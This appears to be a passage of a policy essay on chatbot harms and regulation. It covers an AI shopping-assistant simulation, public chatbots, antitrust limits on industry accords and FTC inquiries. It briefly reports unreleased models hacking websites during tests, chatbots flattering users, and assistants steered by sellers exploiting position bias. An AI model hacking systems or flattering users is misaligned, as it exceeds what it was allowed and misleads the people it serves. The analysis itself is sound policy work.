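Regulators could also stop companies that give advice from profiting when people follow it. The UK has done this with financial advice since 2013, when it barred advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommended. An early review for the regulator found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell. Some advisers also stopped serving people with little to invest, who had paid for advice through commissions without noticing. If chatbot companies lost their income from sellers, they might likewise stop serving people on free plans.

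*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what can go wrong when an AI assistant shops for people. The simulation has six sellers, a marketplace that ranks their products, and one assistant that chooses a product for the customer. The marketplace decides how far to let sellers buy a higher ranking. The sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the assistant, for example with keywords. The sellers and the marketplace learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. The sellers' prices and quality stay fixed.

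The assistant is a formula rather than a real language model. It scores each product on quality and price, then adds points for features that have swayed language models or human shoppers in other research. First place in the ranking adds 1.30 points, while differences in quality and price are worth only about 0.15. The results depend heavily on this assumed imbalance, which Affonso bases on tests in which leading models chose products from the top half of a page 77% of the time.

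Customers' net benefit (quality minus price) fell by 37.1% when the marketplace and the sellers both learned, and by 27.0% when only the marketplace learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned and the marketplace ranked products by quality, because better sellers could afford to promote themselves more. So the sellers' tactics did harm only when the marketplace sold its top places. Only the marketplace came out ahead then, because competing for those places cut the sellers' profits. Each side learned separately to exploit the assistant's tendency to favor whatever came first, without needing a deal, so there would be no agreement for antitrust law to target.

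Affonso concludes that aligning the assistant better with the customer's interests reduces the harm only modestly. An assistant can sincerely look for the best product and still fall for a good position on the page. But the paper's supplementary tests show that the size of the improvement matters a great deal:

| Change to the simulation | Customers' loss |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Assistant gives quality 1.7 times as much weight | 27.5% |
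| People overrule half of the assistant's choices | 15.1% |
| Marketplace also takes 10% of each sale | 14.3% |
| Assistant gives quality four times as much weight | 10.6% |
| Assistant has no biases | None |

A small improvement in alignment cuts the loss by about a quarter, a large one cuts it by more than two-thirds, and removing the biases eliminates it. In this simulation, a product-level fix could therefore be enough if engineers could achieve it. Changing how the marketplace earns its money also reduces the loss considerably. Affonso attributes this to thinner profit margins, which leave sellers with less to spend on bidding for position, but warns that higher fees would also shift money from sellers to the marketplace.

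Affonso suggests barring companies from running a marketplace, setting its rankings and controlling an affiliated shopping assistant at the same time. In the simulation, customers lose even though the assistant earns nothing from the marketplace or the sellers, so it gives little support for separating the assistant alone. A rule about rankings looks more promising. In a further test, the sellers' tactics helped customers as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, but cut customers' net benefit by 69.2% when the ranking depended on payment alone. The marketplace would give up little by following such a rule, since for every dollar it gained from the original arrangement, customers lost about $4 and sellers lost more than $2.50.

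A more general weakness of separation is that an independent assistant still needs an income. If it takes referral fees from shops, it has the same conflict of interest as a financial adviser paid on commission. If it charges a subscription, it gains from making people attached to it. After a regulator splits one company into two, each may still earn more from a harmful design than from a safe one.

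### Publicly funded chatbots

A chatbot funded by taxpayers wouldn't need to sell ads or keep subscribers. Switzerland has built the main component of one: Apertus, a language model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 for anyone to download. Turning a model like this into a service for distressed people would also require an app, safety testing and staff who could step in during a crisis.

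Unlike most chatbot providers, a health service that offered a chatbot would save money when patients recovered and stopped needing help. Goutbeek cites controlled trials in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The trials compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list, so they show that a therapy chatbot can be better than waiting, but not that it is better than ChatGPT. He also warns that European law obstructs the research needed to find out. A clinical study of a commercial chatbot would make it count as a medical device and require the corresponding approvals, even though patients can use the same chatbot at home.

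The public chatbot might fail to attract the people who need it. More than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the flattering chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones, and a candid public chatbot would have to compete with flattering products. If it attracted mainly careful users, the market leader might give up on those users and exploit the rest, as in Banchio and colleagues' model. Many people would also hesitate to confide in a government chatbot. If ministers judged the service by its number of daily users, its managers would have the same target as OpenAI's managers.

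### Agreements between competitors

In the two-firm game, the companies earn more if both restrain themselves, so they could try to agree on restraint without waiting for a regulator. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House on September 29, 2026.

On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the more specific proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing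 the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

This proposal concerns frontier risk, the danger that extremely capable AI will escape human control or help cause a catastrophe. It would do almost nothing about everyday chatbot harm. GPT-4o, the model in many of the worst reported cases, is much less capable than today's models and would presumably fall below any capability limit the companies set now. To reduce flattery, the companies would need a different agreement, such as one to keep their models' flattery scores on a shared test below a set level.

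American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the reason, and judge most others by their effects on competition. Good intentions alone don't make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. If chatbot companies agreed to drop popular features because competition had made those features harmful, they would be relying on much the same argument.

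American television broadcasters had a voluntary code that limited commercials. The Justice Department sued their association in 1979, arguing that the limits made advertising time scarcer and more expensive. A judge found one of the rules illegal in 1982, and the association abandoned the code. Advertisers could raise the same objection to an agreement among chatbot companies to show fewer ads, even if users liked seeing fewer of them.

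Agreements about information carry less antitrust risk. Companies can usually develop a common test for sycophancy, publish their scores and share reports of dangerous failures, as long as they don't exchange prices or business plans and each still decides for itself what to sell. An agreed limit on what products may do is riskier, including the one Altman and Brockman want. Companies can avoid that risk by asking legislators to impose the limit, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Congress can also grant an exemption, as it did in 1990, when it gave the television industry three years to agree on guidelines about violence.

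The law's suspicion is reasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Chatbot companies could similarly agree on a weak safety standard and promise one another not to exceed it.

### What the Federal Trade Commission is examining

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate chatbot harm as a problem with individual products or with the market, because it enforces both consumer protection and competition law. Its inquiries so far have covered different parts of the problem.

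| Inquiry | Products | Business models | Market structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI partnerships, January 2025 | No | Partly | Yes |
| Study of companion chatbots, begun September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Marketing and privacy practices | Not as far as reported |

The January staff report from the FTC (2025) covered partnerships between AI developers and the largest cloud computing companies, which rent out the computers that models run on. These partnerships affect who can afford to build a leading model but have little direct connection with how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager.

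The 2026 investigation is closer to ordinary consumer protection. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC began the investigation in the summer and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The incidents include unreleased models hacking websites during tests, so the investigation isn't mainly about flattery or dependence. But the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertises a chatbot as safe when its own tests show otherwise could be deceiving consumers, whatever its business model.

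The companion-chatbot study is the only one of the three that looks closely at both the product and its finances. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to its press release. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks for each product's monthly revenue and profit, and for any link the company has drawn between revenue and how much people use the product. It also asks for plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including what the company told investors, and which character features the company designed to compete with other providers.

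On the product side, the order requires the companies to describe the harms they tested for before launch and give the job title of whoever approved the launch. They must also list the safeguards they considered and explain why they rejected any. If a company rejected a safeguard because it would have shortened conversations, and its business plan tied longer conversations to revenue, the two answers together would be much better evidence about incentives than anything outside researchers have. The companies must also report how many minutes a day the heaviest 5% of users spend with each product, which an average across all users would hide.

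The FTC's study leaves out Anthropic, which carries no ads, and the maker of Replika, so the FTC can't use it to compare the full range of business models. The study also has no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC must report confidential commercial information in aggregate or anonymous form, so the public may never learn which company rejected which safeguard. When the study began, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such reports often take years, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published this one yet.
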